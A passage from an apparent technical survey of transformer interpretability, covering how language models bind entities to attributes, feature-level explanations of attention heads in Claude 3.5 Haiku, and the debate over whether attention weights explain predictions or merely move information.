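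To test this, the researchers estimated the difference between the two tags. They subtracted the vector at the first country from the vector at the second and averaged over 500 samples, which canceled out the particular countries and left roughly $b_A(1) - b_A(0)$. Adding this difference at "France" and subtracting it at "Thailand" should swap the tags without changing the countries, so the model should pair Alice with Thailand. Swapping the tags on the names should have the same effect, and swapping both should restore the original pairs.

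The table gives the accuracy of LLaMA 30B, scored by what the prompt actually says.

| Tags exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| On the countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| On the names | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| On both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| On both, using random vectors of the same size | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The accuracies near zero are the strongest evidence. If the intervention had only erased the link, the model would have guessed and scored about 0.5. Instead, it consistently gave the other person's city. Accuracy also recovers when both sets of tags change, so the intervention probably wasn't just damaging the vectors.

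When the researchers replaced the whole vector at "France" with the vector of the first country from another prompt, the model assigned that country to Alice, so the tag for a first pair works the same way across prompts. They also altered the position encoding so that the two names appeared to swap places, and the answers hardly changed. The vector itself therefore carries the tag, and the model doesn't have to infer it from the vector's position.

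Tags from one task also work in others. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags in a prompt with three pairs, where guessing gives 33% accuracy. Accuracy was 88% with tags from the same task, 71% with tags from a task about colored shapes, 47% with tags from a task with longer attributes, and 31% with random vectors. Larger models in the LLaMA and Pythia families showed the effect more strongly. But models don't use shared tags for every task. In one question-answering task, Feng and Steinhardt found that the model attaches the answer directly to its label.

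### What happens in longer lists

A tag that in effect means "second pair" works well when there are two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of 20 and found that models supplement it with two other methods. They distinguish:

- *positional* retrieval, which looks for the answer in a particular place in the list, such as the second group
- *lexical* retrieval, which looks for the answer bound to a particular word, such as "Ann"
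- *reflexive* retrieval, which follows a direct pointer to the answer word itself

(Positional retrieval relies on a group's order in the list. This order can be encoded in the vectors, so it is compatible with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that moving the names makes little difference.)

All three normally give the same answer. The researchers separated them with a pair of prompts built so that each method would lead to a different word:

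| | Prompt whose vector they patched | Prompt that received it |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Joe loves ale | Ann loves ale |
| Group 2 | Ann loves pie | Joe loves jam |
| Group 3 | Pete loves jam | Pete loves pie |
| Group 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Ann love? | What does Tim love? |

They copied the vector at the last position, from a layer just before the model retrieves its answer. The patched model should answer "jam" if that vector encodes "second group", "ale" if it encodes "whatever goes with Ann", and "pie" if it is a pointer to "pie". If the patch has no effect, the answer should still be "tea".

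In lists of 20 groups, positional retrieval almost completely determined the answer when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list. When it pointed to the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the others came from a group near the right one, which suggests the position signal is imprecise there.

The answer's position within its group determines which of the other methods takes over, because a token can use information only from tokens before it. In "Ann loves ale", the vector at "ale" can contain information about "Ann", so the model can answer a question about Ann by lexical retrieval. But if the question is "Who loves ale?", the answer is "Ann", and the vector at "Ann" can't contain information about a word that comes later. The model then uses reflexive retrieval, in which it gets a pointer to "Ann" through the word "ale" and follows it back. As expected, reflexive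 retrieval dominated for answers at the beginning of a group and lexical retrieval for answers at the end. In groups of three, the model used both for answers in the middle.

The researchers also tested whether the supposed pointer was just the answer, already retrieved. They took the vector from a prompt whose answer was "cod" and patched it into a prompt that did not contain that word. The model did not answer "cod", which is what one would expect if the vector were a pointer with nothing to point to. When they patched one layer later, after retrieval, the model did answer "cod". So the model can name a word that is absent from its prompt, and the earlier vector must have held something other than the answer.

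Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three methods in a formula for the score of the answer in group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval point to. The position term is a bell curve centered on $i_P$, and each of the others adds to one group only. The width $\sigma$ varies along the list. If it is 0.3 groups, the groups on either side get 0.4% of the peak value, and if it is 2 groups, they get 88%. The weights $w_{\text{lex}}$ and $w_{\text{ref}}$ also vary with the group. The researchers fitted the formula to a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and compared its predictions with the model's probabilities, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement:

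| Formula | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All three methods | 0.94–0.96 |
| Blurred position only | 0.69–0.84 |
| All but position | 0.67–0.68 |
| Exact position only | 0.42–0.46 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44–0.57 |

(The ranges cover answers in different places within the group.) The paper emphasizes the contrast between the full formula and exact position, which does no better than treating all groups alike, but much of that contrast comes from assuming a perfectly sharp position signal. Position alone does fairly well once the formula allows for blur, so these results refine the earlier account more than they overturn it. The agreement is also with averages over 150 patches for each combination of groups, so it doesn't show that the formula predicts the answer to every prompt.

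The same general pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, although the researchers tried all ten tasks on only two of the models. They also put irrelevant sentences between the groups. With about 10,000 tokens of this filler, lexical retrieval weakened and the position signal almost vanished in the first half of the list, except in the first group. They suggest this may help explain why language models tend to miss information in the middle of long texts.

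### From copied words to pointers

Lexical retrieval resembles the induction head, since both find a word by the identity of an earlier word stored with it. But an induction head links a token to the one just before it, while lexical retrieval links words that belong together, even when other words separate them.

Positional and reflexive retrieval differ more from induction. The last position first receives information about where to find a possible answer, rather than the word itself, and a later step uses it to fetch the word. The induction heads in the name circuit also supply a location, but later heads use it to decide which name to avoid. Like function-vector heads, these induction heads can attend as induction does and still write something other than a copy of the token.

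Feng and Steinhardt guessed that attention heads compare tags through their queries and keys. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) gives this some support. It separates two sets of directions in the space where heads match queries against keys, one for a group's place in the list and one for the word's identity. These correspond to positional and lexical retrieval.

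A model may need more than one index for longer texts. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) proposes a grid, with one index for the entity and another for the relation. In its example, a question about where a brush was designed leads to the cell for the second entity and second relation, which gives "France". The entity index alone couldn't distinguish where the brush was designed from other facts about it.

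A model can also keep information about two entities at one token. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports separate "slots" in the token's vector for the current entity and the previous one, but the models tested could use the previous-entity slot for only some purposes. A vector may therefore contain information that the model can use for only some questions, which is another reason to test by intervening on the vector as well as reading it.

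Models don't seem to store every binding permanently at the entity's own token. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) describes prompts in which each of two objects has one color in reality and another in a painting. At each object's token, that object's colors were only slightly easier to decode than the other object's (by 0.07 in a Qwen model and 0.09 in a Pythia model), and this advantage disappeared within about 16 sentences of filler. The paper concludes that the model goes back to the source of the information when a question requires it, which a pointer would make possible.

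Tags and pointers are also harder to read than copied words, because they needn't correspond to anything in the vocabulary. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) examines the part of a model's internal vectors that researchers can translate into words, which accounts for 6–7% of the vectors' variation. Earlier interventions on this part could replace one concept with another, but the paper found that such interventions did not change which item the model assigned to which role. They did slightly shift two of the three models' outputs about roles. Feng and Steinhardt's experiments changed the full vectors, so the two results are compatible if the tags lie mostly outside the part that translates into words.

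## Why heads attend where they do, traced through features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In the later layers of a large model, a head may match on tags, pointers or meanings, and it is often hard to tell which from the tokens it attends to. Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic therefore explain attention through features. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024 and has since replaced.

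### What frozen attention patterns leave out

Anthropic's researchers had already traced some of this model's computations with *attribution graphs*. Each node in such a graph is a feature active on one prompt, and each edge gives the size of one feature's effect on another. To build the graph, they replace the MLP layers with transcoders, which imitate those layers using sparsely active features, and freeze the attention patterns. With the patterns frozen, one feature's effect on a later one is linear, so it has a definite size.

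Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the "Sally" features at the earlier "Sally" straight to the output, so the model copied the name. But the graph doesn't show why any head attended to "Sally" rather than to "visiting", because the attention patterns are frozen and taken as given. It also doesn't show which heads did the copying, because each edge adds up the effects of all the heads. For the two-layer model, both could be determined from the weights.

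### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Before the softmax, the score between a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$ is $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$. Kamath and colleagues train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns a sparse decomposition, on the residual stream at each layer. It rewrites each vector as

$$x_i = \sum_f a_f(i)\, v_f + b + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $v_f$ is the direction of feature $f$, $a_f(i)$ is how active that feature is at position $i$, $b$ is a constant bias, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the error, the part of the vector that the features miss. Substituting this on both sides gives

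$$s_{ij} = \sum_f \sum_g a_f(i)\, a_g(j)\; v_f^\top W_{QK}\, v_g \;+\; \text{terms containing } b \text{ or } \varepsilon$$

Each term pairs something at the query position with something at the key position, and the terms add up exactly to the score. The researchers call these terms *QK attributions* and list them by size.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an "aunt" feature at the second "Aunt" interacts with two features at "Sally". Its interaction with "name of an aunt or uncle" adds 3.0 to the attention score, its interaction with "female first name" adds 0.4, and the bias and error terms add 0.6, for a total of 4.0. If the other 15 positions each score 0, "Sally" gets 78% of the attention. Without the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature, the score falls to 1.0 and the attention to 15%.

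### Which heads carry an edge

An explanation of a head's attention is useful only if that head contributes to the answer. For an edge from a source feature $s$ at position $p_s$ to a target feature $t$ at position $p_t$ in the next layer, the part that passes through attention is

$$\sum_h a_s\, a_t \left(v_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h\, v_s\right) A^h_{p_t p_s}$$

Each term in this sum is one head's *head loading*. It is large only if the head attends from the target's position to the source's and its OV circuit also turns the source feature into the target feature. Suppose $a_s a_t$ is 6. A head with an attention weight of 0.8 and an OV factor of 0.5 has a loading of 2.4. A head with a higher attention weight, 0.9, but an OV factor of 0.01 has a loading of about 0.05.

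The formula covers a single layer because longer paths are too numerous. If each of ten layers has 12 heads, and a path can also skip the heads in any layer, there are $13^{10}$ routes, or about 138 billion, not counting the different positions a path could pass through. Decomposing the residual stream at every layer means each edge crosses only one layer. But it also makes the MLP layers, which the transcoders had made linear, nonlinear again, so edges that pass through them may hold only for the prompt being studied.

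### Induction on "Aunt Sally"

Kamath and colleagues used these two measures to trace the prompt from "Sally" back to the first "Aunt" and from the second "Aunt" back to "Sally".

1. *Labeling the name.* At "Sally", a group of heads attends to the "Aunt" just before it. Their scores come mainly from "first name" features in the query and "title preceding name" features in the key, which respond to words like "Aunt" and "Mr." The heads turn an "Aunt" feature into one that means "the last token was Aunt".
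2. *Finding the name.* At the second "Aunt", a small set of heads attends to "Sally". The feature pairs amount to two rules of thumb: look for any name, and look in particular for the name of an aunt or uncle.
3. *Copying it.* The same heads turn "Sally" features into "say Sally" features, which raise the probability of "Sally".

The researchers tested the second step by steering, which means changing the strength of a feature while the model runs. They picked the heads with high loadings between "Sally" and the second "Aunt", roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. At "Sally", they scaled the "name of aunt/uncle" features, but only where those heads compute their attention scores. The model stopped completing the name by induction and suggested generic names for aunts instead.

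Because the intervention did not change the values, the heads could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it. The result is therefore good evidence that these features guide attention, but weaker evidence that nothing else does. The researchers describe the change as removing the feature, but the caption to their plot refers to steering negatively, and a feature with its sign reversed would drive attention away, not just fail to attract it. They don't report a similar test of the first step.

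The researchers suspect they had to steer so many heads because heads in later layers begin attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stop. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they got the same effect by steering fewer than half as many. GPT-2 small's backup name movers compensate in a similar way.

| | Two-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku on this prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that label the key | Attend one token back, whatever the token | Attend from a first name to the title before it |
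| Label | Identity of the previous token | "Last token was Aunt", "name of an aunt" |
| What the query looks for | A label equal to the current token | Any name, especially an aunt's or uncle's |
| Output | The attended token | The attended token |

Both circuits rely on K-composition, but the two-layer model's rule works for any pair of tokens, including random ones, while the rules found here apply to names and titles. Claude 3.5 Haiku may well have heads that follow the general rule too, since tracing one sentence about an aunt shows only the features active on that sentence.

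*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the same model, examined heads across a wide range of text. It found that induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in the middle layers match more loosely. One middle-layer head matches rhymes. At the end of "gleam", which had not occurred before, it attends to the line break after "dream". The main feature pair is "-ea sound at line end" in the query and "newline after an 'ee' sound" in the key. The OV circuit works as it does in literal induction, turning a line break at the attended position into a prediction of a line break, so only the QK circuit is looser. Other heads matched words across languages, opposites, the first items of two lists, or "aunt" with "uncle".

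These heads fit the looser rule that Olsson and colleagues proposed. A prefix-matching score can miss such heads because it counts only exact matches between tokens.

### Several matches added together

When the aunt is called Mary Sue and the prompt ends in "Aunt Mary", the model continues with "Sue". The match here is much closer to textbook induction, because "Mary" features in the query interact with "token after 'Mary'" features in the key. Separately, "name of aunt/uncle" features interact with each other, since both "Mary" and "Sue" are part of an aunt's name. Cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt/uncle", contribute little.

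The weak cross terms show that the heads make at least two comparisons. Suppose a head compared only a single number from each side. Each term would then be a query number multiplied by a key number:

| | Key: "token after 'Mary'" | Key: "name of aunt/uncle" |
|---|---|---|
| Query: "Mary" | $q_1 k_1$ | $q_1 k_2$ |
| Query: "name of aunt/uncle" | $q_2 k_1$ | $q_2 k_2$ |

If the two matching terms were 3 and 2, the cross terms would also have to multiply to 6, so neither could be near zero. In linear algebra terms, the table has a *rank* of at least 2. Kamath and colleagues call even this a dramatic oversimplification. They also saw other pairs, including one between the query's bias and general name features, which makes the heads attend more to names whatever the query contains.

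When Claude 3.5 Haiku is prompted in French for the opposite of "petit" (small), it outputs "grand" (large). The edges from "small" to "large" features pass through a limited set of heads, whose attention depends on "opposite" features in the query and "adjective" features in the key. Steering the "opposite" features down made the model output "petit" or near-synonyms such as "faible" (weak). Steering the "adjective" features down had a similar but smaller effect.

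*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports a similar concentration in a model trained further to use as few attention connections as possible. When the model answered "small" as the opposite of "large", five query-key pairs in late layers carried 80% of the total effect of the "large" features on the answer. The same analysis of the ordinary dense model gave a much more complicated circuit. Training for sparse attention makes such circuits easier to find, although the sparse circuit needn't be the one the dense model uses.

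### Finding the right option in a multiple-choice question

In another prompt, the model must choose the year World War II ended from (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. It answers "B", and the older graph showed only that it had copied the "B". QK attributions show that the heads involved attend to the second option because "correct answer" features are active around it. The query's bias already increases attention to such features, and the increase is larger when the query also signals that a multiple-choice answer is due.

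The researchers steered the "correct answer" features down on the tokens of option B and, in some runs, up on those of A or C. This changed the model's answer, which supports the account of how it finds the option it has marked as right. It is less clear how the model comes to mark 1945 as right. The "correct answer" features seem to depend on features at "1945" and on features for the end of the war in the question, but error terms hide how the information gets from one to the other.

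These heads are not specific to multiple-choice questions. When Luger and colleagues examined one of them on a broad sample of text, none of the passages that activated it most strongly was a multiple-choice question. The head also attended to relevant content in a sentiment-classification function and in a dialogue, through different features each time. In every case, the key had a feature that marked some content as relevant, the query had a feature indicating that the model was about to produce such content, and the OV circuit copied the content at the attended position.

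The key features for these different cases are almost at right angles in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. This suggests the head has one general behavior, selecting relevant content, rather than several separate ones. Luger and colleagues call this their best guess. They had checked only a handful of examples and had no description of the head precise enough to test on new text.

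### Heads that register whether a statement fits

The model answers "Yes" to the yes-or-no question "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". Two sets of heads respond directly to whether the color and the fruit go together. Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out the color of a banana first and then compare it with the stated color, but they found no clear evidence that it does.

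Both sets can attend from the color back to "banana". *Concordance heads* do so when the color fits, and *discordance heads* do so when it doesn't:

| | Effect of "yellow" with "banana" on the score | Effect of "red" with "banana" on the score | Feature written at the color |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordance heads | Raises it | Lowers it | "Plausible properties of things" |
| Discordance heads | Lowers it | Raises it | "Discordant statements" |

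Later layers turn "plausible properties" features into "correct answer" features, which lead to "Yes". They also turn "discordant statements" features into "false statements about equalities" features, which lead to "No".

The features at "banana" that feed both results are mostly generic noun features, along with some for bananas. They differ somewhat between the two prompts, but not in a way that explains the opposite answers. The answers differ because different heads attend, so a graph with frozen attention patterns leaves out the decisive step.

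To test this, the researchers kept the prompt about yellow bananas and changed only the features that the heads' queries read at "yellow", turning the "yellow" feature down and the "red" feature up. The concordance heads attended to "banana" less, the discordance heads attended to it more, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling up the output of a single head of either type could also reverse an answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" through concordance heads took stronger scaling than turning "Yes" into "No" through discordance heads. The researchers suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, while one clear mismatch is enough to reject it.

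The same heads help to check arithmetic. When the model judges "18+5=23", "numbers separated by an interval of 5" features at "23" interact with the "5" in the sum, which raises the concordance heads' attention to the "5" and lowers the discordance heads' attention to it. Replacing the 5 with a 6 reverses these effects. The model doesn't seem to calculate the sum and compare. Because the test relies on a pattern in the numbers, it could presumably accept some wrong sums, such as 13+5=23, since 13 and 23 also belong to a series that goes up in fives.

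The weights provide a check that doesn't depend on the features. The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ tend to be positive for concordance heads and negative for discordance heads. Elhage and colleagues had used positive eigenvalues as evidence that an induction head matches identical tokens. Here, the signs of the eigenvalues suggest that concordance heads attend where query and key agree and discordance heads where they disagree.

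Luger and colleagues studied another head that attends to what doesn't belong. They wrote 185 sentences of the form "… are all cities in …", each listing five cities, one of them foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the other four. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities point in slightly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17 (1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite). The query and key matrices turn this into −0.47, so the head tends to attend less to the country's own cities. For cities elsewhere, the average is 0.01.

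On ordinary text, the pattern was much harder to see. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. This link can't be found from the tokens alone, because it depends on an earlier head, which had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written Zambian features at "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

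### What the method doesn't explain

QK attributions explain individual scores, but attention depends on how each score compares with the others. For example, a term that pairs a query feature with the key's bias is the same at every key position. It may be the largest term and still have no effect on attention, because the softmax ignores anything added equally to all the scores. Similarly, a general preference for names helps explain why the heads attended to "Sally" rather than "visiting", but not which of two names they would attend to. Kamath and colleagues compute the terms at every position, including negative ones, but someone has to search them by hand to find what kept attention away from the alternatives.

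The feature-level explanation also leaves out position. If a text mentions two aunts, the model should probably prefer the more recent one, but the researchers leave this question open. In models with rotary encoding, the part of an attention score that depends on distance can't be traced to features of the residual stream.

Error terms can hide whole steps, as in the multiple-choice question. A feature's label is a person's summary of the texts that activate it. The calculation shows exactly how much a feature contributes to a score, but not whether "name of aunt/uncle" is the right label for it.

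The researchers chose a few short prompts that earlier graphs had failed to explain, and they warn that a head may have other roles on other prompts. One early-layer head examined by Luger and colleagues does three unrelated things. It attends between line breaks to help measure the width of a line, between the pieces of a long word, and from the last three digits of a year to the "1" in front of them. Even after reading the relevant feature pairs, the researchers couldn't have predicted that its attention within years is strong only for 1000 to 1986. A study using only prompts about years, or only prompts about line breaks, would have given a correct but very incomplete account of this head.

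### Features carried by several heads

The method so far assigns scores and loadings to individual heads. If one behavior is spread over several heads, a better unit might be a feature that uses all of them at once. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, built such units with *multi-token transcoders*, which imitate an attention layer in three steps:

1. An encoder computes how active each feature is at each source position.
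2. Each feature has its own fixed mixture of the original heads' attention patterns, and this mixture carries its activity to other positions.
3. A decoder adds the feature's output vector at the destination.

If $c_{fh}$ is the share of head $h$'s pattern in the mixture for feature $f$, the amount that arrives at position $i$ is

$$z_f(i) = \sum_j \Big(\sum_h c_{fh}\, A^h_{ij}\Big)\, a_f(j)$$

The shares can be negative. Some features attend positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, which subtracts the previous token's contribution from the current token's, much as an edge detector does with neighboring points in an image.

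The researchers trained multi-token transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Induction features relied mainly on heads already known to do induction, and several of these features often used almost the same mixture of heads. Another feature attended to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s.

When the researchers restricted each feature to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to imitate the layer equally well. They took this as moderate evidence that models spread features over several heads. But some of the difference is expected, because a mixture of patterns can fit the layer more flexibly than a single pattern. Jermyn and colleagues asked readers to treat their results like preliminary experiments described at a lab meeting. About a year later, Luger and colleagues still knew of no confirmed case in a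 real language model of a behavior that can be understood only by looking at several heads together.

Multi-token transcoders also inherit the original attention patterns, so they can't explain those patterns. Jermyn and colleagues tried to explain them with a second method, in which each query feature interacts with only one key feature. However many features they allowed, the method relied almost entirely on about 1,000 induction features, and it had trouble reproducing the original patterns. Some of the induction features were easy to interpret, though, including one for surnames and another for syllables that begin with C or K.

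### Work on open models

Anthropic doesn't release the weights of its Claude models, so outsiders can't repeat the steering tests, but they can do similar work on open models. Luger and colleagues published the code for their viewer's interface and a demonstration on Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google. To use the viewer on another model, people have to write the two programs that do the calculations, following a published specification. The public version also omits some functions, such as viewing a head's attention on a sentence the user enters.

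Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* goes further for Qwen3-1.7B, an open model. Visitors can generate attribution graphs in which attention has its own nodes, each listing the query and key features that contribute most to its attention. The graphs rely on Lorsa, a replacement for the attention layers that a team at Fudan University built and that He, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. They report that Lorsa recovers cleaner and more fine-grained versions of known behaviors, including induction. But Lorsa learns its own QK circuits instead of reusing the original attention patterns. The features that explain where Lorsa attends therefore explain the original model's attention only if the two work in the same way, which similar outputs don't guarantee.

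Other methods, such as the one in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, don't need a separate replacement layer. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) splits weight matrices into small components and ties each one to a feature it reads or writes. In GPT-2 small's circuit for completing names, this method recovered components for induction, duplicate-name detection, S-inhibition and name moving without using the earlier labels. The paper also applies it to Qwen-3-8B, but the main evaluation there covered only one attention layer's output matrix. That matrix affects what the heads write, so the evaluation doesn't show why they attend where they do.

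## Whether attention moves information or computes

Much research on attention heads starts from the claim that they move information. The concordance heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku don't fit that claim well, because the model's answer depended on whether those heads attended to "banana" and hardly at all on the information they took from it. The claim can be stated precisely, but it describes only part of what a head does.

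### The case for movement

Once the attention pattern is fixed, a head's output is a linear function of the vectors it reads. Doubling the vector at a source doubles that source's contribution, and the contributions of different sources add up. The head takes a vector from one position, applies a fixed matrix, and adds the result at another position, without comparing sources with each other or combining a source with the destination.

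MLP layers can't move information between positions, because they process each position separately. So any effect an earlier token has on a later prediction must pass through at least one attention head.

In his 2022 blog post *Some intuitions about transformers*, Arora thinks "information flow" would be a better name than "attention". He says an attention head determines where information should go and moves it there, whereas MLP layers "do not move information around". He warns that some of his ideas may be pure speculation. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare the residual stream at each position to addressable computer memory, which heads read from and write to.

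The description of attention as moving information also applies to V-composition, where two heads in sequence act like one virtual head. Elhage and colleagues point out that the combined effect of the two heads is still to move information.

### Attention weights don't measure what arrives

If heads move information, their weights could be read as the amounts moved. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested a related assumption, that the weights show which words led to a prediction. Its main models used a recurrent network rather than a transformer. The network read the text in both directions and produced a vector at each word, and a single attention step then averaged those vectors.

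They compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: how sensitive the output was to that word, and how much the output changed when they deleted it. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. The average τ between the weights and sensitivity was 0.37 on film reviews and only about 0.1 on telling hockey posts from baseball posts.

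Jain and Wallace next changed the attention weights and held the rest of the model fixed. In one negative review, the model had attended mostly to "waste". They found other weights that emphasized "was" and left the output unchanged at 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

They suspected that the recurrent network was the cause, because it mixes information from different words before attention reads them. The vector at "was" may already contain information about "waste". When they used a simpler network that processed each word separately, τ on the film reviews rose to about 0.65. The same mixing happens in a transformer, where every layer after the first reads vectors that earlier heads have added to. A large weight on a position can therefore reflect information from other words, not just the word at that position.

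Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but rejected the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text without changing the part of the model that computes them, so they hadn't shown that any trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation doesn't have to be the only one possible. When a classifier reduces the 179 words of an average film review to a single number, many weightings can give the same result.

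Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether the tasks needed attention at all. With equal weights on every word, the score on sorting news stories fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so changing the weights on that task could hardly reveal anything. (The score is F1, which combines how many positive cases a model finds with how many of its positive answers are right.)

For another test, they imposed ready-made weights on a simple network that saw each word in isolation:

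| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped a network that had played no part in producing them, so they contain information about which words matter. The alternative weights were mostly much worse, but on the anemia task they did as well as the originals, so the worry that the weights aren't unique remains for that task.

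*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) proposes avoiding the dispute by using saliency methods to find which input words mattered, since researchers designed them for that purpose. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) judged that the dispute was unlikely to end soon.

For a single transformer head, the formula is more conclusive than those experiments, because it shows that a source's contribution depends on its value vector as well as its weight. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring the length of the whole contribution, $A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$, instead of the weight alone.

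Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to the 144 heads of BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT's heads attend heavily to the token that separates two passages, yet changing those attention weights made little difference to its predictions. This is because the heads' transformed vectors for the separator were small, and they tended to be smallest where the attention weight was largest (a rank correlation of −0.69). The result supports the idea that a head attends to the separator when there is no useful information for it to collect.

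BERT also seems to reduce the influence of common words through the transformed vectors rather than the attention weights. Rarer words tended to have longer transformed vectors, with a correlation of 0.75, while the correlation between rarity and attention weight was 0.06. The gap narrows when special tokens and punctuation are excluded, with correlations of 0.69 for vector length and 0.28 for attention weight.

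Length still ignores direction, however. In this invented example, a head reads from three tokens:

| Token | Weight | Transformed vector | Weight × vector | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separator | 0.80 | (0.1, 0) | (0.08, 0) | 0.08 |
| Noun | 0.15 | (0, 2) | (0, 0.30) | 0.30 |
| Verb | 0.05 | (4, 0) | (0.20, 0) | 0.20 |

The separator has the largest weight, and the noun contributes the longest vector. But if the next layer reads only the first of the two numbers, the verb has the largest effect and the noun has none. Researchers therefore need to know what later layers read, or intervene and see what changes, to find out what a head passes on.

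*Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow*, a post on a personal blog, describes a toy model that makes the same point. The model receives a row of memory cells and an address, and must output the bit stored at that address. Flipping that bit changed the output about 99.5% of the time, while flipping any other bit changed it about 0.5% of the time. The attention maps showed the look-up plainly when the memory was small, but mostly didn't when it was larger. Even then, patching the residual stream showed the bit's value moving from its cell to the output position.

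So the objection refutes a common way of reading attention maps, which Millière and Buckner also call "thoroughly insufficient" for strong conclusions about how information flows. But it isn't evidence against attention moving information, because information moved in the toy model even though the maps didn't show it.

### Choosing where to attend is a computation

The formulas raise a harder problem for the view that attention moves information. Freezing the attention pattern means treating it as given, but the head has to compute the pattern from the text, and sometimes that calculation is all the computation the task requires.

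Suppose a head can see a start token and one source position. Its query $q$ and the source's key $k$ are each either +1 or −1, and the source's score is $5qk$. The start token's score and value are always 0, and the source's value is always 1.

| Query | Key | Score | Weight on source | Value read | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 5 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 |
| +1 | −1 | −5 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
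| −1 | +1 | −5 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| −1 | −1 | 5 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 |

The output depends on whether the query and key match, even though the value read is the same in every row and so carries no information about either.

No linear function of $q$ and $k$ could produce this column. If the output were $aq + bk + c$, the two matches and the two mismatches would each add up to $2c$. In the table, the matches add up to about 2 and the mismatches to about 0. The head has computed a comparison, which could not have been computed from either position alone.

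Freezing the attention pattern hides the key's effect on the output. If one records the weights for the first row and reuses them after changing the key to −1, the output stays at 0.99. Patching only the values also misses the effect, because the values never change. Patching the key changes the output from 0.99 to 0.01.

Elhage and colleagues recognized the limit in the paper that made the movement view popular. They explain that composing two movements of information gives another movement of information, but add that heads which affect other heads' attention patterns are "not reducible in this way". Induction heads depend on such an effect, because the previous-token head changes their keys.

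A defender of the movement view can answer that information about the key did reach the destination, because the query is already available there and anyone who knows the query and the output can work out the key. That is correct, but it uses "move" so broadly that any calculation whose result depends on a distant input also moves information. Calling attention movement then no longer distinguishes it from computation.

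It is more useful to ask how much of a change in a head's output comes from what it reads and how much from where it attends. Suppose that between two texts the weight on a source changes from $A$ to $A'$ and the transformed vector there from $v$ to $v'$. The source's contribution then changes by

$$A'v' - Av = A(v'-v) + (A'-A)v + (A'-A)(v'-v)$$

The term $A(v'-v)$ is movement in the ordinary sense, because a change in what the source contains arrives at the destination. The term $(A'-A)v$ comes from the change in attention, and the last term comes from both changes together. In the match example, $v'$ equals $v$, so the entire difference comes from the change in attention.

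An induction head can appear to move information or to compare tokens, depending on which texts we test it on. If the text changes from A B C A to A D C A, the head attends to the second position both times and copies D instead of B, which is almost pure movement. If the text changes from A B C A to A B C B, the head attends to C instead of B, and its output changes mainly because the attention weights change.

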